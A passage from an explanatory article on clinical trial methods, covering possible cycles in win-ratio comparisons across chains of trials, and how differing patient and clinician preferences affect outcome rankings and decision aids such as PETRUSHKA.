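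If win probabilities can cycle, a new drug that beats the standard treatment is not guaranteed to beat placebo. Trials often compare a new drug only with the standard treatment when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo, so they cannot check this directly. *Long Run Non-Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* (Demler and Győrffy-Kerekes, 2026) lists several conditions that prevent a cycle of three. One is that the ratio of event rates between any two treatments stays constant over time. Another is that the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating C multiply to at least ½.

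They apply the second condition to two chains of published trials. The table gives the products, first using the estimates and then using the least favourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals. We calculated these products from the published figures.

| Chain of comparisons | From estimates | From least favourable ends |
|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran, warfarin, 1980s care, all patients | 0.43 | 0.30 |
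| The same chain, women only | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Heart valve by catheter, by surgery, no surgery | 0.60 | 0.34 |

In the last two rows, the estimates rule out a cycle, but the confidence intervals do not. A product below ½ does not mean a cycle exists. The method assumes the shared treatment performs equally well in both trials, and it covers only one outcome. Neither paper estimates how often cycles occur across trials or tests for them in trials that combine several outcomes.

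### When patients want different things

Even if each patient's result is measured perfectly, someone must decide which results are better. Clinicians have usually made that judgment, but patients may disagree with them. In *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, a survey of both groups, patients generally ranked uncomfortable but non-life-threatening symptoms as worse than physicians did, while physicians concentrated on traditional medical outcomes.

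Patients' preferences also differ, so a ranking based on average preferences can be wrong for most patients. In the earlier example of remission and nausea, the first drug brings five more patients in 100 into remission than the second but causes 15 more cases of nausea. It is therefore better only for patients who think one remission is worth more than three cases of nausea. If 60% of patients think a remission is worth two cases and 40% think it is worth six, the average is 3.6. A panel using this average would recommend the first drug, although 60% of patients would prefer the second.

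Letting each patient choose would do more good than giving everyone the same drug. Compared with giving everyone the second drug, giving everyone the first does as much good as preventing 3 cases of nausea per 100 patients, and letting each patient choose does as much good as preventing 6 (own calculations). These totals assume that nausea is equally bad for everyone, but the patients' choices do not depend on that assumption.

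Partial credit can use each patient's own grades in the same way. In the antibiotic trial, if a patient grades one event at 60 and two events at 40, doripenem leads by 0.5 points out of 100. If a patient grades them at 90 and 80, levofloxacin leads by 0.2 points (own calculations). Both leads are tiny, so neither patient has much reason from this trial to insist on one drug.

A decision aid such as PETRUSHKA, the antidepressant tool described at the start, can ask for such preferences before treatment begins. In the PETRUSHKA trial, fewer patients stopped their antidepressant when doctors used the tool. But the trial tested the tool's predictions and the patients' preferences together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from asking patients what they wanted.
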